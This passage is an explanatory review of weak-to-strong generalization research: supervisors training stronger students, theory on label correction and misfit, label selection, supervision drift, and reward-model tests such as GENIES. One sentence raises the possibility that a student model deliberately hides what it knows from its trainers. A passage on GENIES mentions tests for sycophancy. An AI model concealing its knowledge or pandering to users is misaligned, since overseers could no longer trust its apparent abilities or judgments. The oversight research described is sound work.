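- It fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and used them to answer the questions directly, to replace the labels, or to discard the labels they disagreed with most.

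EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already extract nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, though the replication can't rule out a better method. More importantly, because results varied so much between datasets, the group concludes that even if a model happens to generalise as intended, someone has to verify this against answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision provides.

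### Where the stand-in differs from a person

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic.

The first is that people's mistakes may be easier to copy. Future models will have seen many of them in human writing, whereas the students had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of a small GPT model. To see how much this might matter, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the end of every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, because a real model would have to work out what a person would say instead of reading it in the prompt. But it shows that the gains depended on the errors being hard to copy, even with the confidence loss.

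The 2025 LessWrong post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* points out that the problem can arise with model supervisors too. If a large model's training text includes many outputs from the smaller model that later supervises it, the large model may already have learned to imitate its supervisor. Newer weak-to-strong experiments would then give worse results than the original for reasons unrelated to the method.

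The second reason is that the answers may have been in the students' training text. That text probably included science questions much like those in one of the datasets, along with forum discussions of them. The labels might then have only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. Future models may learn things that no person has written, which could be harder to elicit. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well when shown just five correctly answered examples as after full fine-tuning, which supports this worry.

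Burns and colleagues tested this with image models. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for DINO, a more capable model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, DINO trained on its labels scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. DINO had never seen a class label before, so it can't have been repeating remembered answers. But it had already learned from photographs of the same kinds of object, so its task was easier than discovering something no person knows.

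Their wider plan also assumes that models trained only to predict text don't have long-term goals of their own and so won't deliberately mislead their trainers. The experiment doesn't test this, and a student that hid what it knew would look like one that had failed to learn.

### The case for running it anyway

Burns and colleagues accept these differences but argue that the alternatives were worse. Earlier researchers had mostly either studied the problem in theory and toy examples, or studied people supervising models less capable than themselves. The first approach gives little evidence about real networks, and the second leaves out the central difficulty of supervising a more capable model. Burns and colleagues keep that difficulty by having a weaker model label the data for a stronger one.

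The setup is also cheap and quick to run. It needs no human labellers and works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, so researchers can try many methods and see how the results change with scale. Developers could immediately use successful methods to train today's models with less human labelling.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" defends its experiment as a first version that others should improve by listing its assumptions and changing them one at a time. It suggests, for example, having schoolchildren label data for the strongest models and checking whether the results are similar. It also calls its methods proofs of concept and doesn't recommend using them in real systems. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a way to compare methods and find out why they fail. It doesn't justify treating a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 80% on public language datasets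 as a forecast for work that people can't judge.

### What later work has changed

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later examined the role of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used copies of two models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor and tested it on predicting which replies people find helpful or harmless. The earliest copies failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones did, and the gains then levelled off as pretraining continued.

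This supports the idea that the labels elicit something the student has already learned. It doesn't show whether the student had learned a general understanding of the task or particular answers. Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could already recover the right answer from the pretrained model, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. Some of that relationship is expected, because their students were linear classifiers attached to a frozen model.

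Elicitation may not be the whole explanation. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors had tended to make different mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, students were right 42% of the time. Chance differences between training runs could account for part of this, but it suggests that students also learn new things from their supervisors.

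If so, the ceiling is not a true upper limit. On average, the supervisors in this experiment scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues propose a higher limit of 89.2%, which counts every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling gets right. Against that limit, the students recovered only about a third of the gap. Reaching it would require knowing which of the two to trust whenever they disagree.

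Several newer methods try to choose among the weak labels in this way. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that throwing out suspect labels also tends to degrade the set of questions, which leaves students weak on hard problems. Its method improves the labels and the questions together, and it reached a PGR of 100% for some models on mathematics benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in earlier studies still fell short of models trained on correct answers, and proposes learning when to trust the supervisor. According to the LessWrong post, one of the original weak-to-strong researchers had stopped working on the approach because it sometimes fails.

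The most serious challenge to the original results comes from having the supervisor label unfamiliar data. Burns and colleagues drew the supervisor's training examples, the student's and the test questions from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the PGR was negative, meaning the student was less accurate than its supervisor. This setup is closer to the real problem, in which people would be labelling material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult.

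Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no correct answers to go by. They first trained it only on examples where all the supervisors agreed. This works if the supervisors make different mistakes, but it would also teach the student any error they all share.

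## When a student drops its teacher's errors and when it copies them

A student can improve on its teacher only if something stops it from fitting the teacher's errors exactly. Burns and colleagues offered only possible explanations for why their larger students copied fewer errors than their smaller ones. Later mathematical work gives conditions under which a student should drop the errors. Most of these conditions depend on how the student represents its inputs, so one student can drop the errors in a set of labels while another trained on the same labels copies them.

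### Similar examples with better labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a crude rule as the supervisor for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise.

A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every word the rule doesn't use. It then repeats all of the rule's mistakes and can only guess when a review contains neither of the rule's two words. In practice, students often do better in two ways. They are more accurate than the labels they learned from, which is called label correction, and they also do well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled, which is called coverage expansion.

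Lang and colleagues explain both outcomes using neighbours, which are examples that a good student should treat alike, such as paraphrases. In this picture, all four reviews are actually positive, and lines connect neighbours.

```
A: labelled positive --- B: labelled negative --- C: labelled positive

|

D: no label
```

A student that gives neighbours the same answer has to call all four reviews positive or all four negative. "Positive" contradicts one label and "negative" contradicts two, so training favours "positive". The student corrects the label on B and also gets D right.

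Now add two more positive reviews that are neighbours only of each other.

```
E: labelled negative --- F: labelled negative
```

The student can call both of these negative without contradicting any label, so it copies the mistake.

The expansion condition limits how many wrong labels can sit in isolated pockets like this one. It compares two sets of examples, *A* and *B*. For every group *U* within *B* that is larger than some minimum size, the neighbours of *U* must make up a large enough share of *A*:

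$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B).$$

If *c* is 0.8 and *U* is half of *B*, the neighbours of *U* must make up more than 40% of *A*. For label correction, *B* contains the correctly labelled examples of one class and *A* contains the wrongly labelled ones. For coverage expansion, *B* contains the unlabelled examples, which need neighbours among the labelled ones. The condition has to hold only for groups that the student's possible answers could pick out, so it depends on the student as well as the data.

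Let α be the share of a class that the supervisor labels wrongly, which must be below half. If the student always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels well enough, its true error on that class is at most

$$\text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

When *c* is zero, the limit is the obvious one, which assumes that every disagreement might be a new error on top of the supervisor's. A larger *c* lowers the limit, because more of the wrong labels have correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues also prove a more realistic version, for students that treat most neighbours alike, but it needs a stricter form of expansion.

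They tested the theory on the film reviews with a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a network that represents similar texts as similar lists of numbers. The errors below are the worst from five training runs, and the limits come from a tighter version of the formula.

| True class | Measured *c* | Rule's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
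| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, although two classes from one dataset are little evidence. On reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, both well below the 50% expected from guessing.

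Measuring *c* requires knowing which labels are wrong and finding the group with the fewest neighbours. Lang and colleagues used a shortcut that can miss that group, so the real value of *c* may be lower than the one they measured.

The theory can apply to the hurried mathematics graders, who mislabel 200 of the 500 wrong solutions, or 40%. If the student treats a neat wrong solution much like an untidy one with the same mistake, passing the neat one means passing the untidy one too, which contradicts a correct label. But if the student's representation separates solutions mainly by neatness, the 200 wrong labels form a separate group, and the student can copy them without contradicting the correct ones. The theory is less useful for research-level proofs. No paraphrase of a school exercise is a research-level proof, so the proofs would need some other kind of neighbour among the labelled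 examples.

### What disagreement can guarantee

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a guarantee that doesn't involve neighbours. It covers tasks with numerical answers and measures error by the average squared difference from the truth. Disagreement, which they call misfit, is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

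$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student copies its supervisor exactly, the disagreement is zero, and so is the guaranteed improvement.

The result needs three assumptions:

- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's answers, out of all those the student could learn.
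- The set of functions the student could learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer and leaves the rest of the network fixed.
- The set contains the truth.

The proof is geometric. Treat each function as a point, so that the error between two functions is the squared distance between their points. The student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, it also contains the line segment from the student to the truth. Moving along that segment can't bring the student closer to the supervisor, because the student is already the closest point in the set. The lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor must therefore meet at a right angle or a wider one. This means the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth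 is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which gives the inequality.

As with student-supervisor agreement, trainers can measure disagreement without ground truth. If the assumptions hold, a disagreement of 0.05 means the student has improved by at least 0.05, even if nobody knows how accurate the supervisor was. But trainers can't use the disagreement to check whether the assumptions hold.

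In simulations, the improvement was almost equal to the disagreement, but it was smaller on real data. Charikar and colleagues used eight small models to supervise MolBERT, a larger model pretrained on chemical data, in predicting properties of molecules from three datasets. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. For the best student on one dataset, this limit was 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07. On the other two datasets, some of the limits were negative, which a squared error can't be.

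The formula was still useful for ranking students. The student with the lowest calculated limit was the best one on two of the three datasets. But calculating that limit requires the supervisor's true error, and measuring that error requires correct labels.

### Where the guarantee fails

The most important assumption is that the student can represent the truth, because its disagreement with the supervisor means something different when it can't. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the models, so that an accurate supervisor taught a student with a poor representation of the task. The disagreement then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data, because the larger student then learned a worse representation than its smaller supervisor.

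They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the true function, but the allowance for this can outweigh the improvement. In the earlier example, if the best function the student could learn has an error of 0.01, the proven limit on the student's error rises from 0.15 to more than 0.25, which is above the supervisor's own error of 0.20.

Language models also depart from the assumptions because many of their tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with its teacher either corrects an error or introduces one, so disagreeing on 5% of questions could raise accuracy by as much as five percentage points or lower it by as much as five. Li and Cai (2026) note in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that later theory extends the result beyond squared error. Trainers still need a reason to think that the student can represent the right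 answers.

Fine-tuning a whole network also breaks the convexity assumption. Charikar and colleagues tried three simple non-convex sets in simulation, and the improvement still tracked the disagreement, but these were small networks and are weak evidence about a language model. Training also often stops before it reaches the closest fit, and Burns and colleagues' confidence loss is designed to push students away from it. In both cases some of the disagreement comes from the training procedure, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that that part is an improvement.

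A shift in the inputs can undo the guarantee even when every assumption holds during training. Suppose the right answer always equals the input *x*, and the student can learn to multiply *x* by any fixed number. The supervisor answers 1.2 when *x* is 1 and correctly answers 5 when *x* is 5. If all the training examples have *x* = 1, the student learns to multiply by 1.2, so it answers 6 when *x* is 5. The student and supervisor then differ by 1, and all of that difference is the student's error.

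Disagreement can also be harmful when the student's training and test inputs are of the same kind. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment with corrupted photographs, the students that did worse than their supervisors must have replaced more correct answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

Li and Cai study students that can only learn some kinds of pattern. Such a student filters out any part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent and inherits the rest. It also has an error of its own if it can't fully represent the truth. For squared error and a linear student that finds the closest fit,

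$$\text{student's error} = \text{error with correct labels} + \text{inherited error}.$$

In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' errors.

The formula shows how such numbers can arise. Suppose the student's error would be 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisors' error of 5 is made up of two parts, 4 and 1. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than its supervisors', if it filters out the larger part, but 2 + 4 = 6, higher than theirs, if it filters out the smaller part. A company that compared supervisors only by accuracy could not distinguish the two cases, because the supervisors' error is 5 in both.

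Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal whether the student has dropped its supervisor's errors or copied them. In their construction, each input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The table compares two possibilities for the correct answer.

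| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between student and supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both columns. Training made things worse by 1 in one case and better by 3 in the other. Any procedure for judging whether training helped, using only the inputs and the answers, must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The misfit inequality doesn't apply to either case, because the student can't represent *v*.

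A fairly small number of correct labels can resolve the choice. To find the best weighting of *m* supervisors, trainers need to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities about the truth, however large the student is. But if the supervisors differ in an important way on only one input in a thousand, a random sample of 100 correct labels has about a 90% chance of including no such input.

These results are exact only for squared error and for students whose training is linear in the labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice. Goel and colleagues' experiments offer some support, since their language-model students gained more from supervisors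 whose mistakes differed from the students' own.

### Choosing which weak labels to keep

Instead of choosing between supervisors, trainers can choose between the labels of a single supervisor. *Trust Functions* describes a method that estimates whether each weak label is correct and keeps only the most promising ones. It has four steps:

1. Run the supervisor on a dataset with known answers, and record which of its answers are right.
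2. Train a small network to predict this from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer.
3. Have the supervisor label a new dataset, and use the small network to score each label.
4. Train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

For general knowledge questions, the small network learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and scored labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, it learned from a standard set of problems and scored answers to harder ones. The students were then tested on AIME, a competition exam. For chess, the labelled and unlabelled puzzles came from the same collection. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the larger students.

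| Task and student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

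All of these students learned from a much smaller supervisor. The one that taught Qwen3-14B chess solved only 6.9% of the puzzles itself.

Selection helped OLMo2-13B a lot on general knowledge but barely helped Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where randomly chosen weak labels already gave most of the improvement. On chess, OLMo2-13B trained with selection was still 13 points behind the same model trained on correct labels.

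Qwen3-14B did better at chess when trained on selected weak labels than on correct ones, mainly because the two sets covered different puzzles. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the official answers. When the researchers replaced those moves with the official ones, the student's accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, still above the 39.9% it reached on randomly chosen puzzles with official answers. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because random puzzles of matching difficulty did not help the larger students.

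When a student trains on only a selection of its teacher's labels, it sees fewer wrong labels but also fewer difficult examples, so it has to generalise to those from the examples that remain. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it relies more on coverage expansion and less on label correction.

The method also needs correct answers from a related task. The small network transferred between multiple-choice tests but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed in advance how many labels to keep. Setting a cut-off by the expected share of wrong labels instead also requires some correct answers from the new task. In a test that aimed to keep this share below 10%, the cut-off kept 16.1% of the labels.

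This dependence matters most when the known answers contain systematic errors. If the hurried graders decided which of the supervisor's answers counted as right, the small network could learn to classify neat wrong solutions as right. The selection step would then concentrate the graders' error in the training set instead of removing it.

### When the meaning of the labels changes

Selection and the misfit guarantee both work best when the weak labels mean the same thing throughout. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, examine what happens when they don't. They define supervision drift as a change in the relation between inputs and weak labels from one context to another. If *x* is the input, *y* the weak label and *c* and *c′* two contexts, then

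$$P(y \mid x, c) \neq P(y \mid x, c').$$

Drift can occur even if the inputs stay the same. If the mathematics graders mark carefully in September but pass anything neat by June, the same solution can get a different label. A model trained on the September labels will then match the June labels less often.

Shoeibi and colleagues used data from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that targets chosen RNA molecules in cells. Biologists want to know how well the targeting works, but the data don't measure this directly. The researchers therefore used a weak label, the change in each RNA molecule's level between day 2 and day 7 in the human cell line HEK293FT. They kept this label fixed and trained models to predict it from RNA levels measured in different contexts.

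They measured success partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the molecules in the same order as the labels and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. A simple linear model trained and tested on day 2 data from HEK293FT scored 0.442. When they trained it on day 2 data from another cell line, K562, and tested it on HEK293FT, it scored 0.399. When they trained it on day 2 data from HEK293FT and tested it on day 7 data from the same cells, it scored 0.008. More flexible models did little better from day 2 to day 7, scoring 0.056 and 0.139. All three also had larger squared errors on the day 7 data than a model that always predicted the average label.

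Good results in one context therefore did not show that the model would work in another, and a change of a few days mattered more than a change of cell line. But part of the failure may come from the label, which Shoeibi and colleagues defined as the day 7 level minus the day 2 level. Other things being equal, a high day 2 reading makes the label smaller and a high day 7 reading makes it larger. A model trained on day 2 readings can learn that high levels go with small labels, and this rule makes its predictions worse when the inputs are day 7 readings. Shoeibi and colleagues argue that leakage would have improved the results across time instead of ruining them. That is a fair answer to the usual worry about leakage, but it doesn't rule out this kind of reversal.

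Their scores also compare predictions only with the weak label, not with how well the targeting worked. The experiment shows that the relationship between RNA levels and the label changed, but not whether the models became worse at predicting what biologists want to know.

Shoeibi and colleagues propose a simple warning sign: whether the features that predict the weak labels change from one context to another. In their data, these associations were fairly stable across cell lines but changed sharply over time. The check needs weak labels from the new context but no ground truth. It can detect that the labels have changed, but not whether they have become better or worse. If the mathematics graders stopped rushing and began to mark accurately, the association between neatness and a pass would weaken, and the check would give a warning even though the labels had improved. If they kept passing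 neat wrong solutions every year, the association would stay the same and the check would miss the errors.

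## Reward models tested on preferences they were not trained on

Reward modelling usually gave the poorest recovery of the three tasks that Burns and colleagues tried, even though its training and test comparisons came from the same source. In use, a reward model also has to score kinds of reply that its raters never compared. Two groups have studied this by training reward models on one set of preferences and testing them on another. The first, in 2023, used correct labels, so its results isolate the effect of changing the input. The second, in 2026, added weak labels.

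### Sixty-nine changes of task

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed using smaller, similar shifts to study how models generalise to work that people can't evaluate, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. Every test question gives an instruction and two responses, and the model has to choose the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50%. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

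Six of the categories contain "extreme" shifts, which greatly change the subject, difficulty, quality, language or setting but are not designed to mislead the model. After training on Python programming problems, for example, LLaMA-30B judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy.

The other two categories contain "probing" shifts, which each test for a particular wrong rule. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. A model that judges instruction-following should reject the answer in capitals, but one that has learned to predict what a typical person would write might accept it. After training on mathematics, LLaMA-30B scored 46% on questions of this type. It scored 92% when Clymer and colleagues trained it on such questions directly, so it could tell the responses apart.

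The extreme shifts alone would have been misleading, because a model trained only on Python can do well on US history without having learned what following an instruction means. It only needs to prefer correct answers, since on ordinary questions the correct answer is also the one that follows the instruction. When the instructions for science questions asked for a wrong answer, LLaMA-30B scored only 42% after Python training.

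### A preference for text that looks like the internet

Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a baseline that had no preference training and chose the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the original language model found more predictable. The fine-tuned LLaMA-30B agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test questions and chose the right response on 66%. It was therefore better at predicting which response looked like ordinary internet text than at choosing the right one.

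One explanation is that the models learned a shortcut, preferring the more predictable response because it was usually the right one in training. If so, models trained on the datasets where this shortcut works best should rely on it most, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They also trained models on datasets where the more predictable response was usually wrong. If the shortcut explanation were right, the link between the models' accuracy and the baseline's should have reversed, but it only disappeared.

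They suggest instead that some features, such as the manner of a helpful and agreeable person, are more salient because they are common in pretraining text. Fine-tuning would then pick up these features more readily than the rarer idea of doing exactly what an instruction requires. They describe their evidence for this as weak. Larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but not on the probing shifts, and they shared more of the baseline's mistakes.

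### How much reading the activations helped

To make a harder test, Clymer and colleagues kept 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. They scored each method by its differential elicitation, which is its improvement over the perplexity baseline as a share of what the model can do:

$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on the target task}}.$$

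If the baseline scores 40%, the fine-tuned model 58% and a model trained on the target task 90%, the result is 18/90, or 20%.

The best method was mass mean shift, which uses a model's activations instead of changing its weights. It averages the activations for good responses and for bad ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then ranks new responses by how far they lie along that direction. Across the 15 shifts it scored 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA fine-tuning and about 48% for a model performing at the limit of its capabilities.

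Most of that lead comes from a single shift, where the better response is always the shorter one in the training set and always the longer one in the test set. Mass mean shift scored 63% on it and LoRA scored 0%, but random guessing would score 52% because the baseline nearly always picks the wrong response. Mass mean shift had mostly avoided the rule "shorter is better" without finding a much better one. Averaged across individual shifts, the scores are about 15% for mass mean shift and 8% for LoRA, slightly higher than the headline figures. Without this one shift, the averages would be 11% and 9%.

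The choice of shifts also favours the alternatives, since shifts were included only if ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on them. Across all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied at 7%. On the probing shifts, mass mean shift led 14% to 9%.

This modest gain is less surprising given that the method finds its direction using the same labelled examples as fine-tuning. If good responses in those examples are also shorter, more helpful and more predictable, the average difference between good and bad responses will include all of these features.

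### Can behaviour separate the candidates?

Clymer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone may not distinguish instruction-following from the many traits that accompany it in training data, and that developers need better ways to read a model's internal representations. But in one of their experiments, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples (about 1%) with examples from the target dataset completely changed the outcome on several shifts, including one that tests for sycophancy, or pandering to the user.

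On the shift from short to long responses, the model still preferred shorter responses even when 65 of its 650 training examples came from the target dataset. Its training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it had fitted those examples too, possibly by memorising them as exceptions.

Trainers can therefore use behaviour to tell two candidate rules apart, sometimes with very little effort, if they have correctly labelled examples on which the rules disagree. Such examples are easy to get for many of the GENIES traps, because anyone can see that an answer in capitals breaks the instruction. But trainers can only write a trap for a wrong rule they already suspect, so this method misses rules that no one has thought of, just as nobody knew about the camera weakness in the diamond story. It also misses cases that no one can label, and the conclusion still holds for both.

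The labels in GENIES are also imperfect. ChatGPT wrote 24 of the datasets entirely and parts of 33 others. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels overall, but only 61% in one dataset that required guessing which online comment had received more votes.

### Adding weak labels

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined a change of dataset with labels from a weaker model. They used six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

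| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length of preferred reply | How often the preferred reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choosing between two replies | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 judging several qualities | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choosing between two replies | 38 | 43% |
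| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choices between safer and less safe replies | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 47 | 34% |

For each dataset, they trained a supervisor, a student and a ceiling as Burns and colleagues did, with the dataset's original labels as the correct answers. They tested all three on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category. They used two model families, with Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B in one and Qwen3 1.7B supervising Qwen3 8B in the other. Across both families, this gave 24 pairings of a training dataset with an unfamiliar test dataset. Each result is an average over three runs.

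They compared their method with three others. The first, plain training, fits the supervisor's labels directly. The second adds the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. In the third, SEAM, the stronger model writes reasons for preferring one reply or the other, and the weaker model then chooses the label.

### Three measures of transfer

Le and colleagues define three measures. Let *A*<sub>student</sub>(*S*, *T*) be the accuracy of a student that was trained on dataset *S* and tested on dataset *T*, and define *A*<sub>supervisor</sub>(*S*, *T*) in the same way. Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's improvement over its supervisor on the dataset they both learned from:

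$$\text{WRG} = A_{\text{student}}(S,S) - A_{\text{supervisor}}(S,S).$$

Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset:

$$\text{AOG} = A_{\text{student}}(S,T) - A_{\text{supervisor}}(S,T).$$

The Net Transfer Score (NTS) subtracts any loss on the original dataset from that gain:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_{\text{supervisor}}(S,S) - A_{\text{student}}(S,S)\big).$$

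The Llama student that learned from HelpSteer3 with the confidence loss shows how they differ. Accuracies are percentages.

| Tested on | Supervisor | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 71.91 | WRG = −2.12 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 61.02 | AOG = 8.06, NTS = 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.89 | 71.53 | AOG = 7.64, NTS = 7.64 − 2.12 = 5.52 |

This student did worse than its supervisor on familiar data but much better on unfamiliar data. A trainer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have rejected it, even though it transferred far better than the plainly trained student, whose AOG on Anthropic Helpful was 1.46.

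A reward model with a high AOG can still be inaccurate. On Anthropic Helpful this supervisor scored 53%, barely better than guessing, so its student could gain eight points and still be wrong on almost two comparisons in five. The NTS also lets each point lost on the original dataset cancel a point gained elsewhere, which is debatable. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with SEAM had an AOG of 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful but an NTS of −5.72, because its accuracy on HelpSteer3 had fallen sharply. A company that needed the model only for comparisons like Anthropic's would still have preferred it to the other students.

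The transfer results are better than the paper's title suggests. Plainly trained students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 pairings, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. Students did worse in Jeon and colleagues' corrupted-photograph experiment, but there the change of input made the training labels less accurate. Le and colleagues' supervisors labelled familiar data, and the unfamiliar comparisons appeared only in the final test, where they were equally new to supervisor and student.

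### A recovered gap of 1537.5%

Le and colleagues also report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the ceiling's gain. For the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss, it was 1537.5%. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling 88.05%, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375.$$

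The student gained 1.23 points. The PGR is so large only because the ceiling gained just 0.08 points, or about one of the 1,222 comparisons in the test set. The scores of the supervisor and the ceiling varied by more than that between runs, with standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.42 points. If the ceiling had got two more comparisons wrong, the PGR would have been about −1,500% for the same student.

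On Anthropic Harmless, this student scored 63.19% and its supervisor 63.58%, an AOG of −0.39. SEAM's PGR in the same setting was even higher, at about 4,200%, but its student scored 8.49 points below the supervisor on Anthropic Harmless.

The ceiling was also a poor estimate of what the student could have achieved. When Le and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on RAIL's original labels, it scored 95.34% on PKU-SafeRLHF, over seven points higher than the ceiling trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. If that score were the ceiling, the student's PGR would be 1.23/7.37, or 17%. The raw gain of 1.23 points does not depend on the ceiling, so it is safer to report than PGR when the supervisor and ceiling have similar scores.

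### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset's weak labels pulls a model's representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, limits this movement. During training they keep a frozen copy of the original model and run each reply through both versions. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

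$$L = L_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance between the two models' activations}.$$

The distance is measured only on the reply, not the prompt, and only at the last layer of the network. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty limits how much the student can change. It was set to 0.0001 using HelpSteer3 and kept at that value for every other dataset. Larger values generally gave worse results because the student could not learn enough from the labels. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and developers can discard it afterwards.

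On the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the AOG on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19 and on UltraFeedback from 4.80 to 7.93. Stopping training earlier gave 3.80 and 6.26. Penalising changes to the model's weights instead of its activations gave 4.16 and 9.03, which beat anchoring on UltraFeedback. Anchoring also helped in a more practical test, picking the best of four UltraFeedback replies. The anchored student picked correctly 48.9% of the time and the plainly trained one 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

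Le and colleagues report that anchoring was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons of WRG, AOG and NTS. That count somewhat overstates the evidence. Anchored students never fell below their supervisors on the original dataset, so their AOG and NTS were always equal and many wins were counted twice. A few published scores also don't match the published accuracies, and recalculating all 60 comparisons from the accuracies lowers the count to 36.

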